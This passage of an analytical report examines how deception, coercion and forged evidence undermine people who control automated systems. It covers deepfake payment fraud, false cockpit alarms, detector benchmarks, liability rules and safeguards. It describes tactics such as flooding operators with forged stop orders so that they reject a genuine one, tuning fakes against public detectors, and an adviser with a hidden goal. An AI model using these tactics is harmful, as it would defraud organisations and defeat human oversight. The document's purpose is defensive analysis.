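However, an operator has less time than a voter to change their mind. Someone who doubts a true story for a day can still vote on the facts a month later, but an operator who spends an hour doubting an order to stop may in effect have refused it. Many orders also arrive in writing, where false claims of fakery worked best. The weaker results for video may be out of date now that convincing fakes are easy to make.

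A fraudster could use the same tactic on a clerk by warning that criminals are imitating head office and telling the clerk to ignore any call to stop the payment. The results for voters suggest that a short statement like this could persuade some clerks, but they don't show how many. If the tactic worked, the clerk's control would be involuntary.

Doubt can be limited to some channels. Thorson (2024), in *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust*, found that news about misinformation made people trust news on social media less but print news more. An operator might similarly become wary of phone calls and rely more on orders from a secure terminal, which would be an improvement if the terminal really were secure. Knowing which phone calls to doubt is much harder. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 people judged recordings of scam calls and mistook human voices for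 AI and AI voices for human.

### How errors change trust in a system

People may also stop trusting a system after seeing it make mistakes. Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) found that people who had seen an automated aid make errors later distrusted even reliable aids. Heuer and Breiter (2020), in *How Fake News Affect Trust*, cite this result but report a study in which a single piece of bad content had no such effect.

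The participants were 82 students at a German vocational school, most of them young men training in IT. They first rated the trustworthiness of individual news stories from 0 to 10, then rated sets of five stories that a machine-learning system had supposedly chosen for them. Sets of five moderately trusted stories received a median rating of 5.0, and sets of five distrusted stories received 3.0. Sets with one distrusted story and four moderately trusted ones received a median of 4.5, which was not significantly different from 5.0 (p = 0.249).

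Heuer and Breiter suggest that fake news may benefit from appearing alongside trustworthy stories. If so, people accepting the false story is a greater danger than people abandoning the system. But the study compared only 19 ratings of one kind of set with 36 of the other, so it could easily have missed a real loss of trust. It is also hard to explain why replacing one of the moderately trusted stories in the mixed set with a highly trusted one was associated with a lower median rating, of 3.0. The students also rated sets of stories rather than the system itself, and they did not use the system to make a decision.

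Newer experiments found that people rate a system lower when it makes errors, sometimes unfairly. Kaufman and Kirsh (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, gave 232 people simulated rides in a self-driving car that explained its actions. When the explanations contained errors, people felt less comfortable relying on the car and rated its driving worse, even though the driving was the same. Errors had a larger effect when they were severe or potentially harmful. An attacker who could alter only the messages on an operator's screen might therefore persuade the operator to switch off a system that was working properly.

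People can also reject the judgments of an accurate system. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants read statements about past experiences and guessed which were lies, with help from an AI lie detector's predictions. They wrongly rejected high-confidence predictions that someone was lying. An alarm is also a confident warning that something is wrong, though operators may be more willing to believe that a pump has failed than that a stranger is lying.

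### Invented accidents

Someone who wants people to stop using a system could spread a false story about it without tampering with the system itself. A rival company might invent a crash by a self-driving taxi, or a campaigner might fabricate a report that a hospital's image-reading tool had missed dozens of cancers.

Two papers give reason to expect such stories to work. In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, people read about imaginary road accidents that were identical except for whether a human or a self-driving vehicle was driving. In five of six scenarios, they blamed the self-driving vehicle more and trusted it less. *The effect of fake news on electric vehicles perception online* (2026) reports that false stories affected how people saw electric cars, a related technology, and that warning people in advance seemed to work better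 than correcting the stories later.

Opinions about a vehicle differ from decisions to use it, however, and even true reports of accidents may have little effect on those decisions. In July 2016, shortly after news of a real Tesla crash, the Boston Consulting Group asked more than 1,500 people in the United States, Germany and China about self-driving cars. Fortune (2016) reported that 48% of Americans and 41% of Germans would try a fully self-driving car, only slightly fewer than the year before. The survey asked only about willingness, and hardly anyone could have bought such a car at the time.

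There is therefore no direct evidence that invented accidents change how people use automated systems. A false story might affect professionals less than the public, because a radiologist who has used a tool for years can weigh the story against their own experience. But the story could still alarm the hospital's managers enough that they withdraw the tool, even if the radiologist doesn't believe it. The radiologist would then lose a useful check on their own work, and if a rival had planted the story for that purpose, the rival would have manipulated the managers' decision.

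### Pilots who silence the alarm

Airline pilots offer better evidence of what happens when a safety system keeps giving false warnings. Armed forces broadcast false GPS signals to confuse drones and missiles, and passing airliners receive them too. The signals can make a plane's ground proximity warning system tell the crew to "pull up" when they are at a safe height. Hunt reports in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* that GPS interference of all kinds affects about 900 flights a day.

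The false warnings sometimes begin hours after a plane has left the area. OPSGROUP's *GPS Spoofing Risk changes, grows* calls them routine and reports that many crews now inhibit the system as a result. A working group whose findings appear on the website of ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, called the number of false alerts "astounding" and feared that they threatened decades of progress in preventing pilots from flying sound aircraft into the ground.

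According to a presentation by the American aviation regulator, the FAA, pilots can either ignore the warnings or follow the required checklists and carry out an emergency manoeuvre each time. One European airline has chosen a compromise, which a manager described in GPS Daily's *False GPS signal surge makes life hard for pilots*. Crews obey the first warning even if they can see it is false, and then analyse what happened. If the warning recurs and the analysis has found no danger, they turn it off and rely on other systems.

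This is sensible, but a crew that has turned the alarm off will not hear a true warning either. The FAA would struggle to tell crews when they can trust the alarm again. GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, published in November 2026 by the US Congress's audit office, found that the FAA lacks the tools to detect forged signals as they occur and investigates only after someone reports a problem.

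Hunt describes no crash in which a crew ignored a true terrain warning. The head of an international pilots' association, whom Hunt quotes, says that passengers need not worry, but he fears that pilots will become desensitised. Pilots' control is diminished, but their actions are not involuntary, because the forces sending the signals are usually aiming at drones and do not care what an airliner's crew does.

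### One real stop order and four forged ones

The airline had to decide how much evidence a crew needs before ignoring a warning. A control room must make a similar decision about rejecting orders, as the hypothetical example below shows.

Over a year, a chemical plant's control room receives five phone calls ordering it to shut down. One comes from the safety manager, who has found a dangerous leak, and the other four from criminals. The operators look for four signs that a call is genuine: a familiar voice, the right phone number, the standard wording, and knowledge of that day's work. A genuine call has only a 90% chance of showing each sign, because the manager may have a cold or borrow a phone, and a forged call has a 50% chance. For simplicity, the signs are independent.

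Each needless shutdown costs £100,000, and refusing the real order costs £2 million.

| Signs the operators require | Chance of refusing the real order | Average number of forged orders obeyed | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two | 0.4% | 2.75 | £282,000 |
| At least three | 5.2% | 1.25 | £230,000 |
| All four | 34.4% | 0.25 | £713,000 |

Requiring four signs instead of three prevents one needless shutdown on average, but makes the operators more than six times as likely to ignore the safety manager. The strictest rule is the most expensive of the three in this example, but it would look best to a company that counted only the forgeries its staff had obeyed.

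The best rule depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If ignoring the leak would cost £20 million, the operators should require only two signs and accept more needless shutdowns. A payment usually calls for a stricter rule, even at the same company, because a genuine supplier can wait a day while the clerk checks.

Better evidence can reduce both kinds of mistake. If a forged call had only a 20% chance of showing each sign, operators who required three signs would obey about 0.1 forged orders a year instead of 1.25, without becoming more likely to refuse the real one.

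An alert from software that detects fakes is some evidence of forgery, but when fakes are rare, many alerts are false. In an example from *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), 1% of items are fake, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of genuine items. At those rates, a control room that refused every flagged order would refuse slightly more genuine orders than forged ones. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), which concerns evidence before the International Criminal Court, treats a detector's alert as a possible reason for closer scrutiny, but not as proof of forgery.

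The best rule also depends on the number of forgeries. If criminals made 40 forged calls to the chemical plant instead of four, requiring three signs would cost about £1.35 million on average, and requiring all four about £940,000. The strictest rule would then be the cheapest of the three, though the operators would still have a one-in-three chance of refusing the safety manager. Someone who wanted the plant to keep running during a leak could therefore make many unconvincing forged calls to push the operators into adopting a rule that often rejects the real safety manager.

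## Who is responsible for a decision made under manipulation

If the operators at the chemical plant refuse the safety manager's real order and the leak injures someone, people will probably hold the operators responsible. But criminals made the forged calls, and managers chose a rule that often rejects genuine orders. A clerk who pays an impostor also acts without controlling the result. How responsible the clerk is depends partly on the kind of responsibility in question.

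### Blame, explanation and repair

People who hold someone responsible may want to blame them, hear their explanation, or make them repair the harm. *Owning Decisions* (Zeiser, 2024) uses "accountability" to mean being open to blame or punishment. Blame or punishment is usually fair only if the person knew what they were doing and had control over it. "Answerability" is the ability to explain and justify a decision. The duty to repair harm is separate from both and can fall on someone who did nothing wrong. For example, if a clerk is tricked into sending a supplier's payment to a fraudster, the company still owes the supplier the money.

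As Zeiser points out, a manager may take the blame for an employee's decision, and someone who relied on an opaque AI system may be unable to explain a decision but still deserve blame for carelessness. Conversely, a clerk who followed every rule and believed a cloned voice deserves no blame, but should still explain who called, what they asked for and where the money went, because the bank may be able to stop the payment. A clerk who discovers the fraud on Monday but is too ashamed to report it until Wednesday may deserve blame for the delay, though not for the payment. A company that punishes every employee who is deceived makes such delays more likely.

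### Whose decision was it?

Zeiser focuses mainly on "attributability", or whether a decision reflects a person's own value judgements. In one example, a recruiter called Susan wants a balance of men and women, sometimes puts team spirit or specialist skills first, and is wary of workaholics. She uses software that ranks applicants, but cannot see exactly how it weighs experience against education or how it treats a commitment to diversity. If she follows its suggestions without understanding which qualities were decisive, values she never endorsed have shaped her choice. Zeiser calls this an attributability gap.

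The gap remains even if the values built into the software happen to match Susan's, because the decision expresses her judgement only if she knows what those values are. The designers could show her the values so she can accept or reject them, or let her adjust them. They could also limit the software to describing applicants, though Zeiser argues that even descriptions can contain value judgements.

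Manipulation can deliberately create a gap between a decision and the values of the person who makes it. A finance director who follows an automated adviser secretly built to favour one supplier makes a choice that reflects the adviser's hidden goal. There is no such gap when one clerk is fooled by a cloned voice and another pays to save a kidnapped child, because both act on their own values. Yet hardly anyone would blame the clerk who saved the child, so knowing whose values a decision reflects is not enough to determine who deserves blame for it.

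### Excuses and careless ignorance

The case for excusing a deceived clerk is that the clerk responded sensibly to evidence the criminal had chosen. Blaming the clerk would mean expecting them to know something that a careful person in the same position would not have known.

A threatened clerk cannot plead ignorance but may have a stronger defence, which is that the act was justified. Philosophers distinguish a justification, which denies that an act was wrong, from an excuse, which concedes that it was wrong but denies that the person deserves blame. A clerk who pays a kidnapper £50,000 of a company's money to save a child's life may well be justified. If the kidnapper instead demanded that an operator cut off a hospital's electricity, obeying could kill many people, and the operator would at best have an excuse.

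Careless ignorance is a weaker excuse, as it was for the man who ignored the warning sign above the treadmill button. How careless a clerk has been depends on their training, how much time they had, and what people generally knew about fakes. An employee who trusted a video call in January 2024, as at Arup, had a better excuse than someone who does the same in December 2026. Responsibility also depends on whether the neglected check would have worked. If criminals had already replaced the supplier's telephone number in the company's records, a clerk who did not ring it was still careless, but the call would only have reached the criminals.

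### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the person operating an automated system can absorb blame in a similar way, despite having had little control over what the system did. This protects the technology's reputation and harms the operator.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that were supplying cooling water. However, the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so they had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. The plant's managers had also ignored filters that kept clogging. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times attributed the accident primarily to human error in a front-page headline.

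Elish finds the same pattern in the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots raised the nose when they should have lowered it. American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew ice could block these sensors and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, led technicians to give patients massive overdoses. The technicians had no way of knowing, and lawsuits and news reports blamed the machine. Elish notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, after investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Operators are more likely to be blamed for a system's failure straight after a well-publicised accident, when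 people can see what the operator did but few know why.

In many payment frauds, the deceived clerk's name is on the transfer, while few people may remember who decided, years earlier, that one clerk could send so much money alone. This supports the claim that responsibility shifts to whoever designed a role that a criminal could exploit so easily. The designer decides how much damage one deceived person can do and has months to think about it, while the clerk may have only minutes to decide on a transfer.

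A manager's bad decision does not cancel a clerk's carelessness or a criminal's guilt, and Elish does not deny that the operators at Three Mile Island made mistakes. Designers can also be excused for failing to prevent an attack they could not have foreseen. Few companies could have foreseen a fake video conference before 2024, but a company that still releases millions on the strength of a video call has little excuse. No company can make a role impossible to capture without making it useless, so its managers are at fault only if they passed up a reasonable way to reduce the risk.

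### How observers assign responsibility

Elish's argument rests on a handful of accidents and their news coverage, so it does not show how often people blame operators unfairly. In an experiment reported in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (Liu and Li, 2026), observers held a person less responsible when AI had done more of the work.

Three hundred adults aged 18 to 35, none of them legal experts, read about an invented legal decision that had turned out badly because it gave too little weight to mitigating information. Each read one of three versions and rated the responsibility of the human reviewer and the AI system from 1 to 7. The table gives the average ratings.

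| What the AI did | What the human did | Human's responsibility | AI's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found and organised documents | Assessed the evidence and made the recommendation | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| Wrote a recommendation with reasons | Could inspect the evidence and revise or reject it | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Did most of the analysis | Mainly checked for obvious procedural errors, then confirmed | 3.87 | 4.76 |

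About two-thirds of the fall in the human's responsibility rating, 1.12 of 1.69 points, came between the first two versions. The reviewer in the second version had full authority to reject the recommendation, yet participants held that person much less responsible than one who had written it. This might tempt reviewers to use a tool to avoid blame. However, the scenarios changed the AI's abilities, the human's authority and the chances to intervene all at once, so Liu and Li cannot tell which of these changes lowered the rating.

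The results do not necessarily contradict Elish. Participants had a clear account of who had done what, unlike readers of the first reports from Three Mile Island. Even the reviewer who did little more than confirm the recommendation received a rating near the middle of the scale. Participants also rated only the reviewer and the AI, which cannot compensate anyone, and not the developers or managers who Elish thinks escape blame.

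The study's records are also incomplete, so Liu and Li can no longer establish why they dropped 18 of 318 candidates or exactly how the software assigned people to the three versions. The experiment does not show how observers would judge somebody who had been tricked, because no one deceived or threatened the reviewer.

### Authorised payments and the British refund rule

Payment law has to decide who bears a loss even when only the criminal is to blame. It distinguishes unauthorised payments, which a thief makes with a stolen card or password, from authorised ones, which the account holder approves. British banks have long had to refund most unauthorised payments. But people tricked into approving a transfer had no legal protection against the loss until 7 October 2024, according to Which?'s *New bank transfer fraud refund scheme sees 86% of losses refunded*. Some banks had refunded them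 under a voluntary code, but today's scheme is compulsory (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026).

A criminal posing as a bank's fraud department might persuade one customer to reveal a password and another to transfer the money. Both customers lose control of their money through the same deception, but the old rule treated them very differently because only the second had "authorised" the payment.

Banks must now repay most victims of authorised push payment scams. The sending and receiving banks each pay half, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *2024 APP scam performance data* (2026). Neither bank lied to the customer, so the duty to repay does not imply blame. It falls on firms that can do something about fraud, since the sending bank can question an unusual payment and the receiving bank provided the criminal's account.

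The rule has several limits:

- It covers individuals, small businesses and small charities, and only transfers between accounts in the UK.
- Banks need not repay more than £85,000 per claim, and may deduct an excess of up to £100.
- They can refuse customers who were grossly negligent, according to Credit Connect's *£66m returned to APP scam victims* (2025), but vulnerable customers have extra protection.

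In the first 18 months of the reimbursement scheme, to the end of March 2026, firms repaid £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in claims that qualified, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). They rejected 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care. The 88% leaves out rejected claims, so it overstates a typical victim's chance of recovering the money. An independent review by the consultancy Frontier Economics found that the repayment rate for all claims had risen from 54% to 65%. The review also estimated that the policy had reduced losses by £73 million a year, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*. Firms that previously had the most fraud improved the most, which suggests that having to repay victims gave them a reason to prevent fraud.

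The review found no evidence for critics' prediction that guaranteed refunds would make customers reckless. The regulator also points to the low number of refunds refused for lack of care, but this is weak evidence because the number would also be low if banks found gross negligence too hard to prove. The fall in losses is more reassuring, though better checks by banks could have offset some extra carelessness by customers.

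The scheme offers the finance clerk little. Qualifying claims involved an average loss of about £1,200, whereas the average business email compromise reported to the FBI in 2025 cost more than the scheme's £85,000 limit. Large companies get nothing, which is partly fair because, unlike pensioners, they design their own payment procedures. But this leaves the company to decide how to treat the deceived clerk.

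Threats also fit the scheme poorly. The regulator defines these scams as cases in which someone deceives a consumer into sending a payment. A parent who pays a fake kidnapper seems to be covered, but one who pays a real kidnapper apparently is not, because they were not deceived, even though they had less choice.

### EU rules in December 2026

The EU's AI Act regulates the companies that provide AI systems and the organisations and professionals that use them. Lawmakers amended it in July 2026 and postponed its rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The AI Act dates below come from the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. The last row covers the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law.

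| Rule | Does it apply on 5 December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation and deception by AI (Article 5) | Yes, since February 2025 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent (Article 5) | Yes, since 2 December 2026 |
| Duty to label deepfakes (Article 50) | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |
| Duty to put machine-readable marks in AI-generated content (Article 50) | Yes, since 2 August 2026 for new systems and 2 December for older ones |
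| Human oversight of high-risk systems (Article 14) | No; from December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products |
| Limits on fully automated decisions (GDPR, Article 22) | Yes, since 2018 |

None of these rules requires an employer to protect the person in control from an outside deceiver. Article 5 comes closest to protecting that person. It prohibits AI systems whose subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. An earlier draft mentioned only subliminal techniques. In *What Is a Subliminal Technique?*, Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues (2023) warned that a narrow reading of that draft would cover little more than hidden signals, such as an inaudible sound that keeps a lorry driver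 at the wheel for too long.

According to the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the Act's final ban on manipulation covers influence that people notice but cannot resist, and systems that learn to manipulate without anyone intending it. A financial adviser with a hidden goal of steering customers into scams would clearly break the rule. A criminal who clones an executive's voice might also break it, because the guidelines do not exempt crime as personal use. But the ban is unlikely to deter someone who already risks prison for fraud.

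Article 5 could have more effect on companies that make the tools. Under the guidelines, they are expected to build in safeguards against foreseeable misuse, and a voice-cloning service that accepts a ticked box as proof of permission may not meet that expectation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the guidelines also call for a narrow interpretation of the ban, and a year after it took effect no authority had announced any action under it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

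The new ban on sexual images could make one form of blackmail harder, though it doesn't help a victim whose blackmailer already has the images. It applies to systems intended to make such images, and to those that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them because they lack reasonable safeguards.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires organisations and professionals to tell people that a deepfake is artificial by the time they first see or hear it. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the label must be noticeable without special tools. A fraudster will leave the label out, and although machine-readable marks may survive in the recording, a clerk listening to a phone call cannot hear them.

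Article 14 of the EU AI Act deals mostly with supervisors' relationship with the machine. It requires providers to help supervisors stay aware of automation bias, but does not mention outsiders who might deceive them. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes an asymmetric division of responsibility for that bias between AI providers and the organisations that use their systems. A provider can warn a hospital's radiologists about over-reliance, but the hospital decides how many scans they must read in an hour. A lawyer could argue that tricking a supervisor is a "reasonably foreseeable misuse" of the system, which oversight under Article 14 must address. That argument would not help most finance clerks, because Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, and ordinary invoice software is probably not high-risk.

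The amendments also softened a duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that people who operated AI for them understood it well enough, but now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

Article 22 of the GDPR protects the person affected by a decision, not the person who makes it. It gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. If a company makes such a decision on the basis of a contract or the person's consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. Zeiser lists several purposes that scholars have suggested for the article, including preventing errors and preserving human responsibility. A reviewer who acts on forged evidence serves neither purpose, but the review may still satisfy the law, as may one that approves the automated decision without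 checking it.

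## Safeguards when evidence can be faked

A legal right to human review does little good if the reviewer sees only forged evidence, so organisations need other ways to protect the people who control their systems. The right safeguard depends on the kind of attack. For example, a call to the real chief executive would expose a cloned voice, but it would not help if an attacker were holding a hostage to coerce the operator.

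| Failure | Main safeguard | How the safeguard can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Deception: a forged request looks genuine | An independent check, such as a call to a number on file | The criminal supplied the number |
| Coercion: a threat forces someone to obey | Limits on what one person can do | The criminal threatens a second person too |
| Manipulation: hidden influence steers a decision | Disclosure, and advice that the person can contest | Whoever is behind the influence discloses nothing |
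| Distrust: someone rejects a genuine order | A reliable way to prove who sent the order | The sender has lost the means of proof |

### Detection software outside the laboratory

People do little better than guessing at recognising deepfakes, and detection software is unreliable too. Developers often report near-perfect scores on standard collections of fakes, but those scores fall sharply on the fakes people actually encounter. Many other checks would be unnecessary if the software were reliable.

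*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that internet users flagged as suspicious in 2024. It measures them by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Open-source detectors' AUC was 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on older collections. The abstract reports a 50% drop for video, but the detailed scores imply about 41%. Most of these detectors had scored close to 1 on the older collections, so the drop left them close to 0.5.

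The best commercial detectors were right about 78% of the videos, 89% of the audio and 82% of the images. The audio figure is inflated because the researchers sometimes labelled a clip fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed. Chandra and colleagues estimate that trained analysts reach at least 90% accuracy. But their analysts also looked for original recordings and read fact-checkers' reports, so some of that accuracy came from independent checks rather than from better detection by eye or ear.

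Open-source detectors have since caught up a little. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, reached 81% on the same images by choosing better training settings for a detector that Chandra and colleagues had tested.

Commercial tools also differ enormously. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 detectors, five of them commercial, on 79 fake and 21 genuine images, all chosen to be difficult.

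| Commercial tool | Fakes caught | Genuine images wrongly flagged | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 98.7% | 3 of 21 | 0.2 seconds |
| Reality Defender | 83.5% | 2 of 21 | 21.9 seconds |
| TruthScan | 35.4% | 0 of 21 | 5.3 seconds |
| Hive | 30.4% | 0 of 21 | 1.7 seconds |
| Sightengine | 25.3% | 0 of 21 | 1.1 seconds |

Twenty-one genuine images are too few to measure false alarms reliably. A tool that flagged none of them could still have an actual false-alarm rate as high as about 16%, at the 95% confidence level. Some of the weaker results also reflect a cautious alert threshold more than a poor detector. TruthScan's AUC was 0.92, so it usually scored fakes higher than genuine images, but few fakes scored high enough to trigger an alert.

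The experiment also shows why a buyer should distrust a single accuracy figure. GLM-5.2, a general-purpose AI model, classified every genuine image as fake and was still 71% accurate, because most of the images were fake.

Newer fakes are even harder to detect. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors on silent five-second videos of people speaking in public, most of them generated by seven recent AI models. The detectors' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 on an earlier collection but only from 0.44 to 0.70 on the new one. One detector scored 0.35 on videos from commercial models, which means it usually rated real videos as more likely to be fake than the generated ones. All nine were trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of videos with altered faces, whereas the new fakes were generated entirely by AI. Detectors trained on recent fakes might do better.

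In November 2026, Yang, Wang and colleagues reported in *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* that detectors with about 99% accuracy on FaceForensics++ reached only 68.2% on real-world fakes. They blame outdated training material and the subtitles, stickers and beauty filters that people add to videos online. Chandra and colleagues found that music similarly impairs audio detectors, raising the rate of missed fakes by 26%. Detectors may also learn to rely on incidental features of a collection that happen to separate its fakes from its genuine items. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites evidence that much of the apparent progress comes from such shortcuts.

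Criminals can deliberately exploit weaknesses in deepfake detectors. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), simple changes to a file's quality defeat most open-source detectors. Anyone can also run a fake through a publicly available detector and keep adjusting it until it passes.

### Ten fakes among 10,000 requests

Even a much better detector would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose, hypothetically, that a company receives 10,000 payment requests, of which 10 are fake, and its detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine requests. It flags 9 fakes and about 500 genuine requests, or about 509 in all. Under 2% of the flags are right:

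P(fake | flag) = 9 / (9 + 0.05 × 9,990) ≈ 1.8%

The detector is still useful for deciding which requests to check. If a confirmation call takes five minutes and staff cost £40 an hour, checking all 10,000 requests costs about £33,000. Checking only the flagged ones costs about £1,700 but misses one fake. Assuming the calls expose every fake, checking every request is cheaper overall only if the missed fake would cost more than about £32,000.

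### Calling back on a known number

To check independently, the clerk ends the call, finds the executive's number in the company's own records and calls it. The quality of the fake does not affect who answers.

Official guidance in several countries recommends checking suspicious requests through a separate, trusted channel. The Swiss National Cyber Security Centre's *Week 31* (2026) tells people who doubt a caller to hang up and call back on a number they know. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) advises people to find a number independently and never to give anyone a login code. The Singapore Police Force (2025) tells companies to verify urgent transfer instructions through established channels. Friends Against Scams, a British campaign, warns that criminals can fake the number on the screen. It recommends waiting a few minutes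 after hanging up, then dialling 159, which connects people to their bank.

Criminals can get around a call-back by supplying the number themselves. FINRA's *Deepfakes and Vishing* describes fake voicemails that sound like investment professionals and ask people to call a given number to verify their identity. Criminals can also say the boss is unreachable, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that fraudulent requests often arrive when the executive really is hard to contact. A company can prepare by naming a deputy who can confirm payments and by requiring payments to wait if nobody can be reached, so that the executive's absence doesn't become a reason to skip the check.

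The FBI also suggests that families agree on a secret word. This is quick and works on any phone, but a criminal who hears the word once can use it again, and a frightened parent may forget to ask for it.

Some of the same guidance tells people to look for flaws such as distorted hands, strange shadows or a lag in the voice. The FBI acknowledges that AI-generated content is "often difficult to identify", and its staff have warned that scammers now generate video for live chats with supposed executives. Although a visible flaw is a good reason to refuse a request, the absence of flaws is weak evidence that the request is genuine.

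Banks can automate part of the check by comparing the payee's name with the name on the receiving account. IT Brief Australia reports that Australia's version, Confirmation of Payee, has made more than 150 million checks since July 2025. Zepto, a payments company, says that a third of the payments checked on its platform in the first half of 2026 needed a closer look. Very few of those payments can have been fraudulent, so the service probably has the same problem as the hypothetical detector. It would also miss a criminal who had opened an account in the expected name, as the man in Amsterdam did with altered selfies.

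### What training achieves

A call-back helps only if employees remember to make one. The best evidence on training concerns phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to get people to click a link or reveal a password.

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed an eight-month experiment at an American hospital system with more than 19,500 employees. The hospital sent simulated phishing emails, and most employees who clicked on a link saw a training page. A randomly chosen control group saw only an error message. Training reduced the average failure rate by just 2%. The content of the email mattered far more, since some emails fooled 1–2% of recipients and others about 30%.

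One reason is that few people paid attention. More than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed fewer than a quarter of them. Those who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click on a later link, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) is more encouraging. Over 12 months of simulated emails with immediate feedback, one organisation's failure rate fell from 8.5% in January to 2.8% in August, then averaged 4.2% in the final quarter. The study could not fully rule out other explanations, and Ho and colleagues warn that a falling rate may only mean that the later emails were less tempting. At least 35.5% of employees still fell for an email at some point. New employees made up less than a tenth of the workforce but about a quarter of the failures, a good reason not to let them release large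 payments alone.

Both studies measured clicks, not responses to a cloned voice. Still, training staff in the simple habit of calling back before any unusual payment seems more promising than teaching them to recognise fakes that experts and software miss. Managers also have to accept these calls, because a clerk whose boss complains about one will probably not make another.

### Two people and one fabricated call

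U.S. Bank advises companies to arrange payments so that no single person can request, approve and execute a transfer. This limits the damage when a clerk is deceived or threatened, but only if the second person adds new evidence.

Suppose, hypothetically, that two approvers each miss 40% of fakes. As with two people listening to a cloned voice, both miss only 16% if their judgements are independent. If both rely on the same fabricated video call, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the figure could be close to 40%. The general formula uses *r*, the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are always the same:

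P(both miss) = 0.4² + *r* × 0.4 × 0.6

If the two approvers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, both miss the fraud in 28% of cases. If the correlation were high, a third approver watching the same call would add little, but a second approver who phoned the executive could expose the fraud at once.

Adding a second approver can also hold up more genuine payments. If the approvers judge genuine calls as badly as fake ones, each wrongly rejects 40% of genuine calls. When either can block a payment and their errors are independent, they hold up 64% of genuine payments (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). The two approvers should therefore do more than watch a call and vote on whether it looks real. One could handle the request while the other confirms it through a separate channel.

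Ulster Bank suggests that help desks verify callers through a three-way video call with the caller's line manager. This is a useful check if the help desk invites the manager using the company directory. If the caller brings the manager into the call, the manager could also be a deepfake, as in the video conference that deceived Arup's employee.

### Limits and delays

Payment limits reduce the loss when every other check fails. They need to cover the total sent over a period, because a criminal can get around a limit on single payments by asking for more payments. Arup's employee made 15 transfers averaging about HK$13 million. If the company had capped total payments to new accounts at HK$10 million a day, it could have lost at most HK$70 million in seven days instead of HK$200 million.

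A delay helps only if something can expose the fraud before it ends. Arup's employee believed the story for about a week, so a 24-hour wait might only have postponed the first transfer. The wait would have been more useful if the payment system had also notified the real chief financial officer, who could have cancelled the payment.

A delay also gives police time to respond to a threat, but it can prolong the danger to a hostage, and criminals may use the time to make further threats.

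Payment delays mainly inconvenience honest users. A company may miss a discount or a deadline, and a family buying a house may have to wait for the keys. Delaying only unusually large payments and payments to new payees avoids most of these problems, since regular suppliers keep the same accounts for years.

### Signed instructions

A digital signature lets a clerk verify an order without judging a voice or a face. The chief executive's device holds a secret number called a private key, and the clerk's software holds a matching public key. The device calculates a signature from the private key and the text of the order. The clerk's software uses the public key to check that the signature fits the text. Changing even one digit of the account number makes the check fail, and nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one.

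The order also needs a serial number and an expiry time, because otherwise a criminal could copy a genuine signed order and send it again later.

Signed orders protect against both obeying a forgery and rejecting a real order. Without them, the chemical plant's operators had to choose between a strict rule that often made them refuse the safety manager and a lenient one that led them to obey criminals. With signed orders, they could shut the plant down as soon as the manager told them to and ignore the forged calls.

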